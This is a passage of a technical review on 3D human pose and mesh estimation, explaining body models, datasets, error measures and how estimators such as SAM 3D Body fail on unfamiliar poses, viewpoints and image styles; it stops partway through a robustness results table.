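# Human pose and shape estimators under distribution shift, and automated testing for their failures

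## How pose and shape estimators work and how their errors are measured

Human pose and shape estimation means inferring the 3D positions of a person's joints and the surface of their body from a camera image. Computer vision researchers also call it human mesh recovery because the usual output is a mesh, a body-shaped surface made of small polygons. Animators and biomechanics researchers use it to record movement without a studio, and robots and self-driving cars can use it to track people nearby.

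Nearly all current estimators are neural networks that learn from labelled images. On people and scenes like those in the training images, the best estimators place joints with an average error of a few centimetres. When a person is upside down or filmed from overhead, the same network can misplace whole limbs. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. An input that differs markedly from the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

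### From image to skeleton

The simplest estimators are 2D keypoint detectors. A keypoint is a marked point on the body or face, such as a wrist or the corner of an eye, and the detector predicts the pixel position of each one, usually with a confidence value. Training data is fairly easy to get because people can label keypoints by clicking on them in a photograph. Much of it comes from COCO, a collection of hand-labelled everyday photographs that *Microsoft COCO* (2014) introduced. COCO holds more than 200,000 images, and its original body labels mark 17 keypoints per person, according to *Human keypoint detection for close proximity human-robot interaction* (2022).

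A "lifting" network estimates a 3D skeleton from a 2D one. It takes $n$ detected points, or $2n$ numbers, and outputs a 3D position for each joint, or $3n$ numbers. *A simple yet effective baseline for 3d human pose estimation* (Martinez, Hossain and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple lifting network with six linear layers that beat the best systems of the day, including ones that worked directly from pixels. Its average joint error on a standard studio dataset was 62.9 mm with 2D points from a detector and 45.5 mm with the true 2D points. Errors in the detected points therefore accounted for about 17 mm, and most of the error remained even with perfect 2D input.

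Lifting is still in use. *PandaPose* (2026), for example, starts from an off-the-shelf 2D detector, though its lifting stage also uses image features around each joint. A pure lifting network receives only the 2D points, so clothing and background can affect it only through them. Manzur, Vela and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoseBench3D* that such a network also loses visual cues, such as which limb is in front of which.

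### Body models

Joint positions leave a good deal open. They do not fix how far a forearm has twisted about its own axis, and they give no surface at all. A parametric body model fills the gap: it is a function that turns a short list of numbers into a complete mesh. The standard one is SMPL, which Loper, Mahmood and colleagues introduced in *SMPL* (2015). It has the form

$$M(\beta,\theta)=W\big(\bar T+B_S(\beta)+B_P(\theta),\;J(\beta),\;\theta,\;\mathcal W\big)$$

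The model starts from $\bar T$, a template body of 6,890 vertices. The shape numbers $\beta$, usually ten of them, add offsets $B_S$ that make the body taller, heavier or differently proportioned. The pose numbers $\theta$ add smaller offsets $B_P$ for how flesh deforms when a joint bends. The function $J$ computes where the joints lie inside that particular body, and the skinning function $W$ rotates each vertex around them. The weights $\mathcal W$ set how strongly each bone moves each vertex. There are 72 pose numbers: three for the rotation of each of 23 joints relative to its parent, and three for the direction the whole body faces. Loper and colleagues learned the shape offsets from about 2,000 body scans of each sex and the pose-dependent offsets from 1,786 scans of people in varied positions.

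The articulated pose consists of the joint rotations without the body's facing direction. The distinction matters because each rotation also moves the joints further along the limb. *Human3.6M* (Ionescu, Papava and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 30-degree error, which misplaces only the wrist if it occurs at the elbow but misplaces every joint if it occurs in the body's overall rotation.

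SMPL computes joint positions from the body surface, so a change in girth can shift the skeleton. *MHR* (Ferguson, Osman and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer model, the Momentum Human Rig, that keeps skeleton and surface separate. It has 127 joints and 204 parameters for pose and skeleton, 68 of which set limb lengths and similar proportions. Its surface coefficients do not change height or limb length. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's current estimator, which predicts MHR parameters rather than SMPL parameters. Many test sets still use SMPL, so Yang and colleagues convert the estimator's meshes to the SMPL format for those tests.

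### Fitting and regression

One way to get body parameters from an image is to fit them. Bogo, Kanazawa and colleagues (2016), in *Keep it SMPL*, first run a 2D keypoint detector and then adjust SMPL until its joints, projected into the image, land on the detected points. Their method, SMPLify, minimises

$$E(\beta,\theta)=E_J+\lambda_\theta E_\theta+\lambda_a E_a+\lambda_{sp}E_{sp}+\lambda_\beta E_\beta,\qquad E_J=\sum_i w_i\,\rho\big(\Pi(J_i)-x_i\big)$$

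Here $\Pi$ projects the model's joint $J_i$ into the image, $x_i$ is the detected keypoint, $w_i$ is the detector's confidence in it, and $\rho$ is a distance penalty that limits the influence of outliers. The other terms keep the body's pose and shape plausible. $E_a$ penalises elbows and knees that bend backwards, $E_{sp}$ penalises body parts that pass through each other, and $E_\beta$ penalises unusual shapes. $E_\theta$ is the pose prior.

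A pose prior is what a model has learned about which poses are likely, and it determines the estimated pose where the image is ambiguous. For SMPLify's explicit prior, Bogo and colleagues took about a million poses from motion-capture recordings of some 100 people and approximated them with eight Gaussian clusters, so that a pose is penalized more the farther it lies from the nearest cluster. When something hides a joint, the detector's confidence $w_i$ drops, the image term has less weight, and the prior determines the limb's position.

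The alternative is regression, in which a network maps pixels to body parameters in one pass. *End-to-end Recovery of Human Shape and Pose* (Kanazawa, Black and colleagues, 2017) introduced HMR, a network that much later work followed. HMR outputs 85 numbers, which are the SMPL pose and shape parameters plus three for a simple camera. It starts from the average body and corrects it iteratively. Few photographs come with 3D labels, so training mostly penalises the distance between projected joints and hand-labelled 2D ones. This penalty can be low even for bodies with impossible joint angles. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore trained 25 small discriminator networks on a large collection of real 3D bodies, one for each joint's rotation, one for the whole pose and one for shape, and penalised any output that the discriminators could distinguish from a real body. The discriminators are again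 a pose prior, now stored in network weights. Without them or 3D labels, the network produced contorted figures whose joints still projected to the right places.

*PCHMR* (2026) reports that fitting generally yields a better mesh than regression but is often too slow for real-time use. SMPLify, a fitting method, took 20 to 60 seconds per image. SPIN combines the two approaches, as Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) summarise in *PoseExaminer*. Its regression network supplies a starting point for the fit, and the fitted body then serves as a training label for the network.

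### Where the labels come from

Annotators cannot mark depth by clicking on a photograph. In *Recovering Accurate 3D Human Pose in The Wild* (2018), von Marcard, Henschel and colleagues call manual 3D labelling of ordinary photographs almost impossible. Datasets therefore get their 3D labels from equipment or algorithms, and the choice of method limits which people, places and movements they can contain.

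The most accurate labels come from studio motion capture, in which cameras track reflective markers on the body. Human3.6M, the most popular dataset of this kind, has 3.6 million poses from 11 professional actors performing 15 everyday scenarios indoors. Four video cameras filmed them in a usable area of about 4 by 3 metres. The actors' body mass index ranged from 17 to 29, so none were obese by the usual medical definition. Most of the poses closely resemble another pose by the same actor. Ionescu and colleagues counted a pose as distinct only if at least one joint was more than 100 mm from where it was in every other pose by that actor, and 12% of the frames met this criterion.

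AMASS is a large archive of motion capture without matching images, which researchers use mainly to train pose priors. *AMASS* (2019) gathered many older collections and converted them all to SMPL bodies. *HUMOS* (2024) reports that the archive holds over 50 hours of movement from 480 people, but *AI Choreographer* (2021) reports that only 17.8 minutes of it is dance. *AI Choreographer* also introduced AIST++, a dance dataset with 30 performers, 10 genres and about five hours of motion. Its 3D poses were reconstructed from video from nine viewpoints, with no markers on the dancers.

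Body-worn sensors make it possible to record reference poses outside a studio. For 3DPW (3D Poses in the Wild), von Marcard and colleagues attached motion sensors to people's limbs and filmed them with a hand-held phone as they walked through a city, drank coffee or took a bus. The dataset has seven subjects and 60 sequences, totalling 51,000 frames, or under half an hour of video. The method corrects sensor drift using 2D keypoints from the video. Its average joint error was 26 mm on a separate studio dataset with marker-based ground truth, so the reference labels in 3DPW are probably also off by a couple of centimetres.

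For ordinary photographs, labels can come from automatically fitting a body model to the image. These labels, called pseudo-ground truth, are cheap and cover far more people than any studio could, but they inherit the weaknesses of fitting. Yang and colleagues report that they often contain systematic errors in pose, shape and camera position. In their own pipeline, which is more careful than most, annotators correct the 2D joints by hand, a detector adds 595 points on the body surface, and an optimiser then fits the mesh. But the fit starts from the current estimator's prediction and is penalised for moving away from it, so some of that estimator's biases can remain in the labels used to train the next one.

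Synthetic images avoid the measurement problem because the software that renders each body already has its exact parameters. *Scene and Human in One World* (2026) trains on one such dataset, BEDLAM2.0. However, synthetic datasets cover only the bodies that someone chose to render. SURREAL, an older one, takes its movements from a motion-capture archive and so inherits that archive's range of poses. Liu and colleagues object that synthetic test sets of this type mostly contain standing, sitting and walking.

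### Error measures

Let $p_i$ be the true 3D position of joint $i$, $\hat p_i$ the predicted one, and $N$ the number of joints. The usual measure is the mean per joint position error:

$$\text{MPJPE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat p_i-p_i\rVert$$

Evaluators normally shift the predicted skeleton so that its pelvis coincides with the true one before computing MPJPE, as in *Monocular Models are Strong Learners for Multi-View Human Mesh Recovery* (2026). This makes sense for judging posture, since distance is hard to recover from a single camera because a small person nearby can look like a large person farther away. But an estimator can then place a worker a metre too far from a machine and still score an MPJPE of zero.

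PA-MPJPE is more forgiving. Before measuring, the evaluator finds the scale $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that bring the predicted skeleton as close as possible to the true one, a step called Procrustes alignment:

$$(s^*,R^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{s,R,t}\sum_i\lVert sR\hat p_i+t-p_i\rVert^2,\qquad \text{PA-MPJPE}=\frac1N\sum_i\lVert s^*R^*\hat p_i+t^*-p_i\rVert$$

After Procrustes alignment, PA-MPJPE measures only error in the articulated pose and in relative proportions. If a man lies on the floor and the estimator returns the same posture standing upright, PA-MPJPE is zero. That estimate may be acceptable to an animator who will turn the figure anyway, but it is useless for a fall detector.

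Per-vertex error (PVE, or MPVPE) applies the MPJPE formula to the vertices of the mesh, 6,890 of them for SMPL, and so registers a wrong body shape or a twisted forearm that joint positions miss. PCK, the percentage of correct keypoints, counts hits instead of averaging distances. For true and predicted image positions $x_i$ and $\hat x_i$,

$$\text{PCK@}\alpha=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[\lVert\hat x_i-x_i\rVert\le \alpha d\big]$$

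where $d$ is the size of the box around the person. At $\alpha=0.05$ and a box 600 pixels high, a keypoint counts as correct within 30 pixels. Some benchmarks apply the same count in 3D with a limit in millimetres. Lastly, there is the maximum joint error, $\max_i\lVert\hat p_i-p_i\rVert$, which evaluators report far less often.

The choice of measure matters because an average can hide a large error at one joint. Suppose that in a skeleton of 24 joints, 23 are off by 20 mm and one wrist is off by 400 mm. The MPJPE is $(23\times20+400)/24\approx 36$ mm, which looks very good next to the 54.8 mm that SAM 3D Body averages on 3DPW. With a 100 mm tolerance in 3D, 96% of the joints count as correct. Yet the hand is badly misplaced, and it may be the only part of the person near the blade. A skeleton with every joint off by 36 mm has about the same MPJPE but no badly misplaced joint. Of the measures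 above, only the maximum joint error clearly distinguishes the two skeletons, at 400 mm for the first and 36 mm for the second.

Averaging over images dilutes failures in the same way. If 99 images have an MPJPE of 30 mm and one has 500 mm, the dataset average is under 35 mm. Ionescu and colleagues raised nearly the opposite complaint about MPJPE, that a single badly predicted joint can have an unbounded effect on the score of a whole dataset. They proposed measuring the share of joints whose error exceeds a tolerance instead. One extreme error should not decide a comparison between two methods, but someone responsible for a machine that uses an estimator wants to know about it. For this reason, several of the testing methods in later sections count failures. PDP, for instance, records how often a change to one attribute of an image raises the error by more than a set amount.

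Scores from different datasets are also not directly comparable. Manzur and colleagues note that there is no agreed position for the hip and spine joints, and that the hips are wider apart in Human3.6M than in 3DPW. An estimator trained on one convention will show errors when tested on the other, even if it estimates the posture correctly.

### Why estimators might fail on unfamiliar input

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for failures under distribution shift. All three could be true, but they predict different patterns of error, so it is better to treat them as hypotheses until there is enough evidence to judge them.

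*Ambiguity and the pose prior.* Several 3D poses can project to the same image. Suppose a forearm is 250 mm long and, seen from far enough away that perspective doesn't matter, spans only 200 mm across the camera's view. Then the wrist is $\sqrt{250^2-200^2}=150$ mm nearer to the camera than the elbow, or 150 mm farther away. The wrong choice puts the wrist 300 mm from its true position without any error in the image. Each tilted bone has two such options, so a dozen of them allow $2^{12}=4{,}096$ skeletons. Martinez and colleagues recall early work that used the limits of human joints to rule out some of these skeletons but rarely narrowed them to a single pose. The choice among the rest depends on the pose prior, which favours poses that were common in training. Errors should therefore concentrate in rare poses, in depth, and in joints that the camera cannot see. The visible joints of a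 wrong skeleton should still line up with the person in the picture, so if they don't, something other than depth ambiguity has caused the error.

Networks may perform badly on unfamiliar images because their training data is too narrow. *PoseBench3D* reports that the cameras in Human3.6M stood about 1.6 metres high, with a spread of only 5 centimetres, and about 5 metres from the subject. A ceiling camera or a robot's camera at arm's length is far outside that range. The recordings also lack some body types, clothes and joint angles. Manzur and colleagues plotted limb positions in Human3.6M and 3DPW and found that neither dataset covers the range that human joints allow. If narrow training data is the main cause of the errors, adding the missing cases should greatly reduce them.

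Pseudo-ground-truth labels can be wrong because they come from a fit, which relies on its prior where the image is ambiguous or a limb is out of sight. The labels are therefore likely to be worst on hard poses, and to err toward ordinary ones. A network that reproduces them will look accurate on any test set whose labels have the same fault. Wrong labels differ from other causes of error in that relabelling the same images, without adding new people or poses, should reduce the error.

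All of this concerns natural distribution shift, in which the people, poses, clothes or cameras differ from those in training but nobody is trying to cause an error. In a deliberate attack, by contrast, someone alters an input to fool the network, for instance by changing pixels too slightly for a human to notice. An attack requires some access to the image or the scene, whereas a natural failure can happen because someone sits down in an unusual way. The distinction depends on the kind of input, so a tester can use an attacker's search techniques to look for natural failures. Liu and colleagues do this with a simulator of human images, searching for realistic poses, some of them common in everyday life, on which an estimator's error is large.

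## Tests on real images from unfamiliar sources

Cross-dataset evaluation is a direct way to test an estimator under distribution shift. Researchers train the estimator on one dataset and measure its error on another that a different team recorded. This requires no new data and shows how large the errors can get. It is less useful for explaining why they occur, because two datasets usually differ in cameras, people, movements and labels all at once.

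### Lifting networks away from Human3.6M

Manzur and colleagues built PoseBench3D (2025) as a common test bench for lifting networks. They compared 18 configurations, all trained on Human3.6M, on that dataset's own test actors and on three other datasets. These were 3DPW, the synthetic SURREAL, and GPA (Geometric Pose Affordance), in which 13 people interact with objects in a studio. The team ran 16 of the configurations itself, using 2D keypoints computed from the true 3D joints. *AugLift* (2025), another paper on lifting, explains that such keypoints lack the noise that a detector adds.

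The figures for the other two configurations come from earlier papers. Both methods model the camera's viewpoint. One is by Wang, Shin and Fowlkes (2020), in *Predicting Camera Viewpoint Improves Cross-dataset Generalization for 3D Human Pose Estimation*. The other is a 2024 method by Saad Manzur and Wayne Hayes, who are also among the benchmark's authors. A selection of the results, as MPJPE in millimetres:

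| Method, trained on Human3.6M | Human3.6M | GPA | 3DPW | SURREAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraFormer | 36.4 | 259.1 | 309.0 | 150.5 |
| SEM-GCN | 47.0 | 262.3 | 315.3 | 118.3 |
| Martinez and colleagues' network | 41.4 | 205.6 | 226.2 | 110.0 |
| D3DP | 39.6 | 189.7 | 148.6 | 127.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.0 | 98.3 | 109.5 | 114.0 |
| Manzur and Hayes | 33.5 | 92.3 | 95.8 | 65.6 |

GraFormer, a transformer network, had the lowest error on Human3.6M of the 16 configurations tested, but the highest average error across the four datasets. On 3DPW, it placed joints an average of 309 mm from their true positions, more than the length of a forearm. A good score on the training dataset's own test images is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model will perform on other datasets.

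Procrustes alignment lowers all of these errors, so Manzur and colleagues infer that many networks produce a well-formed pose with the wrong orientation. This explanation fits D3DP, whose error on 3DPW falls from 149 to 74 mm, but it fits GraFormer poorly, since 189 mm of error remains after the best possible alignment.

### What can differ when the input is only keypoints

Clothing, background and lighting cannot explain these errors, because they do not affect exact 2D keypoints. The cause must be in the numbers the network receives or in the 3D labels its output is compared with.

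Scaling turns out to matter a lot. By the average camera figures that PoseBench3D lists, a person 1.7 m tall is about 375 pixels high in Human3.6M and about 950 in 3DPW. Dividing by the size of the image, a common way to prepare the input, does not fully remove the difference. Manzur and colleagues therefore tried z-score standardisation on two networks. This replaces each coordinate $x$ by

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

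where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dataset in question. With 3DPW's own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the error on 3DPW fell from 226 to 141 mm for Martinez and colleagues' network and from 315 to 154 mm for SEM-GCN. On Human3.6M itself, errors rose by 7 to 11 mm.

Nobody had added people, poses or cameras to the training data, so much of the original error came from the format of the numbers rather than from hard postures. But an installed system could still make the larger error because, as Manzur and colleagues point out, the mean and standard deviation of new data are usually unknown in use. *SEAL-pose* (2026), which tests networks across Human3.6M and another studio dataset, also lists sensitivity to input formatting as a common problem in 3D pose models.

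Differences in joint definitions, such as where Human3.6M and 3DPW place the hips, probably matter less. Placing a hip differently directly adds only the distance between the two positions to the error at that joint, likely a few centimetres. This is enough to make a comparison between two estimators that differ by 3 mm unreliable, but it cannot account for a rise of 270 mm.

The remaining candidates are range of motion and camera angle. Wang and colleagues had already tried to separate them.

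### Camera viewpoint

Wang and colleagues compared the same four datasets and a fifth, MPI-INF-3DHP, whose 14 cameras stood at several heights, some of them on the ceiling. To separate posture from viewpoint, they attached a set of axes to each body. With the pelvis at $p_p$ and the left and right shoulders at $p_l$ and $p_r$, the axes are

$$u=\tfrac12(p_l+p_r)-p_p,\qquad f=(p_l-p_p)\times(p_r-p_p),\qquad r=f\times u$$

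so that $u$ runs up the torso, $f$ is perpendicular to it and gives the direction the person faces, and $r$ points sideways. The rotation between these axes and the camera's is the viewpoint, and the joint positions measured along them are the posture.

With viewpoint and body size removed, the postures in the five datasets overlapped heavily. A small network trained to guess which dataset a posture came from was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. The viewpoints differed much more. In Human3.6M the actors mostly faced toward or away from a control centre while four cameras filmed from the corners, so the views clustered around 30 and 160 degrees to either side of the front. In 3DPW people mostly faced the camera.

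Range of motion is therefore unlikely to explain the average drop. These results don't show whether rare postures cause the worst errors, because they hardly affect either the overlap or the guessing network's accuracy.

To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues also trained an image-based estimator to predict which of 100 viewpoint clusters an image belonged to, and discarded that prediction at test time. They call the improvement significant in the abstract, but the reductions in error they print are sums over four test sets. Before the change, the network trained on Human3.6M had an error of 53 mm on that dataset and 105 to 119 mm on the others. Its summed reduction is 10.6 mm, an average of under 3 mm per test set. For the other training sets, the average reduction is between 2 and 5 mm. Viewpoint could still be an important cause of the higher error on the other datasets, since an extra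 training task cannot supply views that the training images lack.

Manzur and colleagues offer more direct evidence that rare viewpoints go with larger errors. They divided the possible viewpoints into patches of 5 by 10 degrees and compared the number of training images in each patch with the test error there. For models trained on Human3.6M, the rank correlation was −0.61 on SURREAL, −0.36 on GPA and −0.20 on 3DPW. A correlation of −1 would mean that error always falls as the number of training images rises. But the link is weakest on 3DPW, where several of the lifting networks have their largest errors.

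They also count the low average errors of the two viewpoint-aware methods, the lowest in the comparison, as strong evidence that viewpoint matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues' estimator did slightly better on 3DPW without the viewpoint task (108.7 mm error) than with it (109.5 mm). Its advantage over the lifting networks, which take keypoints rather than images, must come from something else. It may come from cropping and rescaling the image around each person, which largely removes the differences in scale that hurt the lifting networks, or from the 25,000 everyday photographs that Wang and colleagues added to its training data. Only the method by Manzur and Hayes keeps its error below 100 mm on every dataset.

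### The same architecture with and without the test domain

Comparing a network's error on its own dataset with its error on a new one doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar images, because the new dataset may also be harder. Wang and colleagues' baseline network, trained on Human3.6M, had an error of 53.2 mm on that dataset and 108.7 mm on 3DPW, a difference of about 55 mm. The same architecture trained on 3DPW had an error of 100.6 mm on 3DPW, only 8 mm lower than the network trained on Human3.6M. The equivalent gap was 51 mm on GPA and 81 mm on SURREAL, so unfamiliarity mattered much more there. This comparison is also imperfect, because 3DPW has about 22,000 training images and Human3.6M over 300,000, and the small training set could be why the network trained on 3DPW did poorly.

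A better test keeps the architecture and nearly all of the training data the same, and adds or withholds only the source under test. Yang and colleagues did this for SAM 3D Body. They assembled 38,600 test images from five sources that rival estimators had not trained on. Ego-Exo4D shows people at skilled activities, divided into physical ones and procedural ones. Harmony4D has people in close contact during sports, Goliath is a studio capture, and a set of synthetic images varies the camera widely. SA1B-Hard consists of 2,600 difficult photographs with 2D labels only. For each source, Yang and colleagues report a version of SAM 3D Body trained without it and a version trained on everything, including other images from that source. The table gives MPJPE in millimetres:

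| Test set | Best earlier estimator | SAM 3D Body, source left out | SAM 3D Body, source included | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-Exo4D, physical | 58.8 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 12.7 |
| Ego-Exo4D, procedural | 60.2 | 47.4 | 36.3 | 11.1 |
| Harmony4D | 70.8 | 54.0 | 33.9 | 20.1 |
| Goliath | 54.5 | 46.5 | 28.8 | 17.7 |
| Synthetic | 80.7 | 75.5 | 47.2 | 28.3 |

The two versions share their design, training method and test images, so the last column comes close to measuring the effect of unfamiliarity alone. Leaving a source out raised the error by 31% to 61%.

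Comparing finished models cannot show how much of a lead comes from better design and how much from training on images from the test source. The three earlier estimators in the test, CameraHMR, PromptHMR and NLF, were trained on 6, 9 and 48 datasets respectively, and they also differ from SAM 3D Body in architecture and labels. On the synthetic set, the full SAM 3D Body beat the best of them by 33.5 mm, but that lead fell to 5.2 mm when its training data contained no images from the same source. On Ego-Exo4D's physical activities, more than half of the lead remained.

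An unfamiliar source differs in more than its bodies and poses. Images from the same source also share cameras, rooms and labelling errors, and a network can learn all of them. The last column is therefore best read as the performance lost on an unfamiliar source, with unfamiliar people or poses accounting for some of the loss.

Performance on outside data has nevertheless improved a great deal. SAM 3D Body was not trained on images from EMDB, a set of videos of people wearing body sensors. Its error on EMDB is 61.7 mm, compared with 118.5 mm for HMR 2.0, a 2023 successor to HMR.

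### Ordinary and difficult images

Yang and colleagues also sorted SA1B-Hard into 24 categories and scored three estimators on each. They used PCK averaged over five tolerances, from 1% to 10% of the size of the box around the person. The first row below, which they label "in-the-wild" body shapes, is the closest to ordinary photographs. The last two columns show how many points each category differs from that row.

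| Category | CameraHMR | PromptHMR | SAM 3D Body | Gap, CameraHMR | Gap, SAM 3D Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 87.6 | 85.7 | 90.8 | – | – |
| Inverted body | 46.1 | 39.8 | 78.2 | 42 | 13 |
| Lying down | 51.3 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 36 | 19 |
| Overhead view | 55.1 | 43.7 | 73.3 | 33 | 17 |
| Contortion or bending | 47.1 | 42.6 | 65.2 | 41 | 26 |
| Lower body out of frame | 39.3 | 46.5 | 62.0 | 48 | 29 |
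| Upper body out of frame | 62.4 | 56.0 | 64.5 | 25 | 26 |

On ordinary images, the three estimators are within about 5 points of each other. On inverted bodies, SAM 3D Body leads by 32 points, and the gap between its results on these and on ordinary images is 70% smaller than CameraHMR's. Its gap is 37% to 47% smaller for people lying down, overhead views, contortion and a missing lower body, but no smaller for people whose upper body is outside the frame. The remaining gap for people lying down matters for fall detection and patient monitoring, where that posture is common.

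A shortage of training images is a likelier explanation for failures on inverted bodies than depth ambiguity or hidden joints. Depth ambiguity alone would leave the visible joints lined up with the person in the picture, but the joints CameraHMR predicts for inverted bodies often don't line up, and inversion by itself does not hide them. Yang and colleagues attribute most of their gain on inverted bodies and splits to the hard poses they added to the training data.

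*Modeling Uncertainty Propagation in 3D Morphable Models* (2026) reaches a similar view with its own estimator, which predicts a range of possible bodies instead of a single one. The estimator is competitive with SAM 3D Body on 3DPW but worse on EMDB. The paper hypothesises that modelling uncertainty helps with ambiguous images but cannot make up for poses missing from the training data. SAM 3D Body had far more training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

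Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 3D, with 28 categories that software assigned by rule. CameraHMR's error rose from 47 mm on the easiest poses to 206 mm on those in the "very hard" 3D category, and SAM 3D Body's rose from 25 to 111 mm. SAM 3D Body nearly halves the absolute gap, but its error on the very hard poses is still about four and a half times its error on the easiest, much the same ratio as CameraHMR's. With severe truncation, where most of the person is outside the frame, SAM 3D Body's error is 114 mm.

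Views from above add little error in this test, at 39 mm against 35 mm for an average view. The 2D test, by contrast, showed a 17-point gap for overhead photographs. One possible reason is that the 3D test images came from synthetic data and from studios with more than 100 cameras. SAM 3D Body's training data includes two captures with that many cameras and a large synthetic set, so the model had probably been trained on similar views from above.

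### Who chooses the hard cases

SAM 3D Body's developers chose the images in SA1B-Hard, which could have made the test either too easy or too hard for their model. They chose them with the same software that they used to find difficult training images, so the test resembles part of the training data. But they tuned that software to find images on which their model did badly. The leave-one-out comparison gives a rough limit on how much the resemblance helped. Without the related training images, SAM 3D Body's overall score on SA1B-Hard dropped from 76.6 to 73.1, still above the 66.5 of NLF, the best of the earlier estimators.

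The labels may favor SAM 3D Body. For images that this software selected, annotators started from joint positions predicted by a current version of the model and corrected them where needed. At the strictest tolerance, 1% of the box, a keypoint on a person 600 pixels high must be within 6 pixels of its label. If an annotator leaves a slightly wrong prediction in place because it looks about right, the model's error isn't counted, though an error of the same size by another model would be.

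The ranking changes when test cases are chosen differently. *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (Cao, 2026) presents FAB, a newer estimator derived from SAM 3D Body, and a benchmark called FAB-Hard. Jinkun Cao, who also co-authored the SAM 3D Body paper, selected the benchmark's images by properties such as torso tilt, sport or amount of occlusion, not by any estimator's error. On the benchmark's extreme poses, the error was 68.6 mm for SAM 3D Body, 62.9 mm for FAB-L (the default version of FAB) and 52.8 mm for NLF. However, NLF placed fewer keypoints correctly in the image on these poses, 68.5% against SAM 3D Body's 78.3%. The 2D categories above are therefore a poor guide to which estimator gets depth right.

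Selecting test images by their properties doesn't remove the advantage an estimator has on datasets it trained on. The extreme poses in FAB-Hard came from EMDB, MOYO and RICH. FAB-L trained on other recordings from MOYO and RICH, and NLF trained on RICH. Cao also tested the estimators on handstands, cartwheels, dancing and similar sequences from EMDB alone, which is not in FAB's training data. NLF's error was 67.4 mm, SAM 3D Body's was 67.0 mm and FAB-L's was 71.1 mm. NLF's 16 mm lead over SAM 3D Body disappeared, and FAB-L, which had also been ahead of SAM 3D Body, fell behind it.

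The same pattern appears in ordinary tests. FAB-L, which was trained on images from 3DPW, RICH, Harmony4D and EgoBody, is more accurate than SAM 3D Body on all four. It is less accurate on the main EMDB test, with an error of 61.0 mm against SAM 3D Body's 57.3 mm. Cao lists yoga and gymnastics among the cases where FAB still fails.

### Labels and test procedures

Yang and colleagues avoided existing single-camera datasets for their 3D categories because the pseudo-ground truth in those datasets is too inexact, probably most of all on hard poses. Labels from several cameras have faults too. In EgoBody, a dataset of people interacting indoors, the labelled bodies have legs that are too short for their torsos. In Harmony4D, Cao found that the labelled direction of the foot differed from the output of two image-based estimators by more than 20 degrees for 21% of feet, about twice the rate on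 hand-labelled photographs. SAM 3D Body's error on Harmony4D rose by 20 mm when the dataset was left out of training. Some of that increase could come from not having learned the dataset's labelling errors, although feet make up only a few of the 24 joints.

Differences in test procedure add a further uncertainty of several millimetres, sometimes more. *InstantHMR* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally score EMDB on 24 joints and 3DPW on 14, so errors on the two are not quite comparable. When *Modeling Uncertainty Propagation in 3D Morphable Models* re-tested SAM 3D Body, its figures differed from the published ones, possibly because the original evaluation code is not public. Cao reproduced the published 3DPW result to within 0.3 mm, but on Harmony4D he measured 49.2 mm for SAM 3D Body on what he describes as the original test split, while Yang and colleagues report 35.6 mm for the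 version with the same image encoder. That discrepancy is larger than the penalty for leaving out either half of Ego-Exo4D. It does not affect the leave-one-out comparison if Yang and colleagues scored both versions the same way, but it is a reason not to compare millimetre figures across papers.

Most of these tests also give the estimator a correct box around the person, whereas an installed system must find the person first. When Cao replaced the annotated boxes in FAB-Hard with those of an automatic detector, SAM 3D Body's error rose from 69 to 126 mm on acrobatics and martial arts, and from 75 to 111 mm under occlusion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the second set excludes people the detector missed. Excluding them is unlikely to have raised the error, so the true increase may well be larger. In a separate test on 191 videos from fixed cameras, FAB's own detector lost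 the subject in 23. Most of the frames in those videos showed distant people doing push-ups and dips.

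## Experiments that change one factor at a time

The cause of an error is easier to find in a controlled experiment, which keeps the pose the same and changes one thing, such as the lighting or the person's coat. If the estimate then gets worse, the change is the likely cause. This is hard to do with real people because they can't repeat a pose exactly after changing clothes, so researchers alter existing photographs or create new images by computer.

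### Damaged and restyled photographs

Blur, noise and heavy compression leave each joint at roughly the same pixel, so a damaged photograph can keep its original labels. In *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to the 5,000 validation images of COCO. They used the resulting dataset, COCO-C, to test 2D keypoint detectors trained only on undamaged images. They measured average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100. A detected person counts as correct if the keypoints are close enough to the labels for a person of that size, and the score is averaged over ten levels of strictness. A detector built on ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 70.4 on the clean images and an average of 47.8 on the damaged ones. Motion blur and zoom blur lowered scores the most, and changes in weather or brightness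 the least.

*PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to PoseBench3D, repeated the test with 60 models, ten kinds of damage and five severities. Models that were more accurate on clean images also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on damaged ones. ViTPose-H, one of the most accurate, fell from 78.8 to 65.0 AP, keeping 82%, while a version of HigherHRNet fell from 67.7 to 43.7, keeping 65%. Motion blur and random noise reduced accuracy the most. Masking, which blanked out patches of the image over keypoints, did not follow the general pattern. Poseur, which outputs coordinates directly, kept up to 89% of its accuracy under masking, while ViTPose-H, which produces a map of likely positions for each keypoint, kept 85%. Ma and colleagues suggest that direct prediction makes better use of the rest of the body.

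For ordinary camera faults, then, progress on clean benchmarks has brought robustness with it. The same is less clear for changes of style. Liang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SDPose*, converted the COCO validation photographs into Monet-style paintings, Japanese woodblock prints (ukiyo-e) and colour sketches, and kept the original labels. They also made a damaged set at medium severity. The table shows AP for their own detector, SDPose, and for Sapiens-2B, a large detector whose makers pre-trained it on images of people:

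| Test images | Sapiens-2B | SDPose |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| Damaged | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Woodblock style | 62.3 | 66.1 |
| Monet style | 59.6 | 64.0 |

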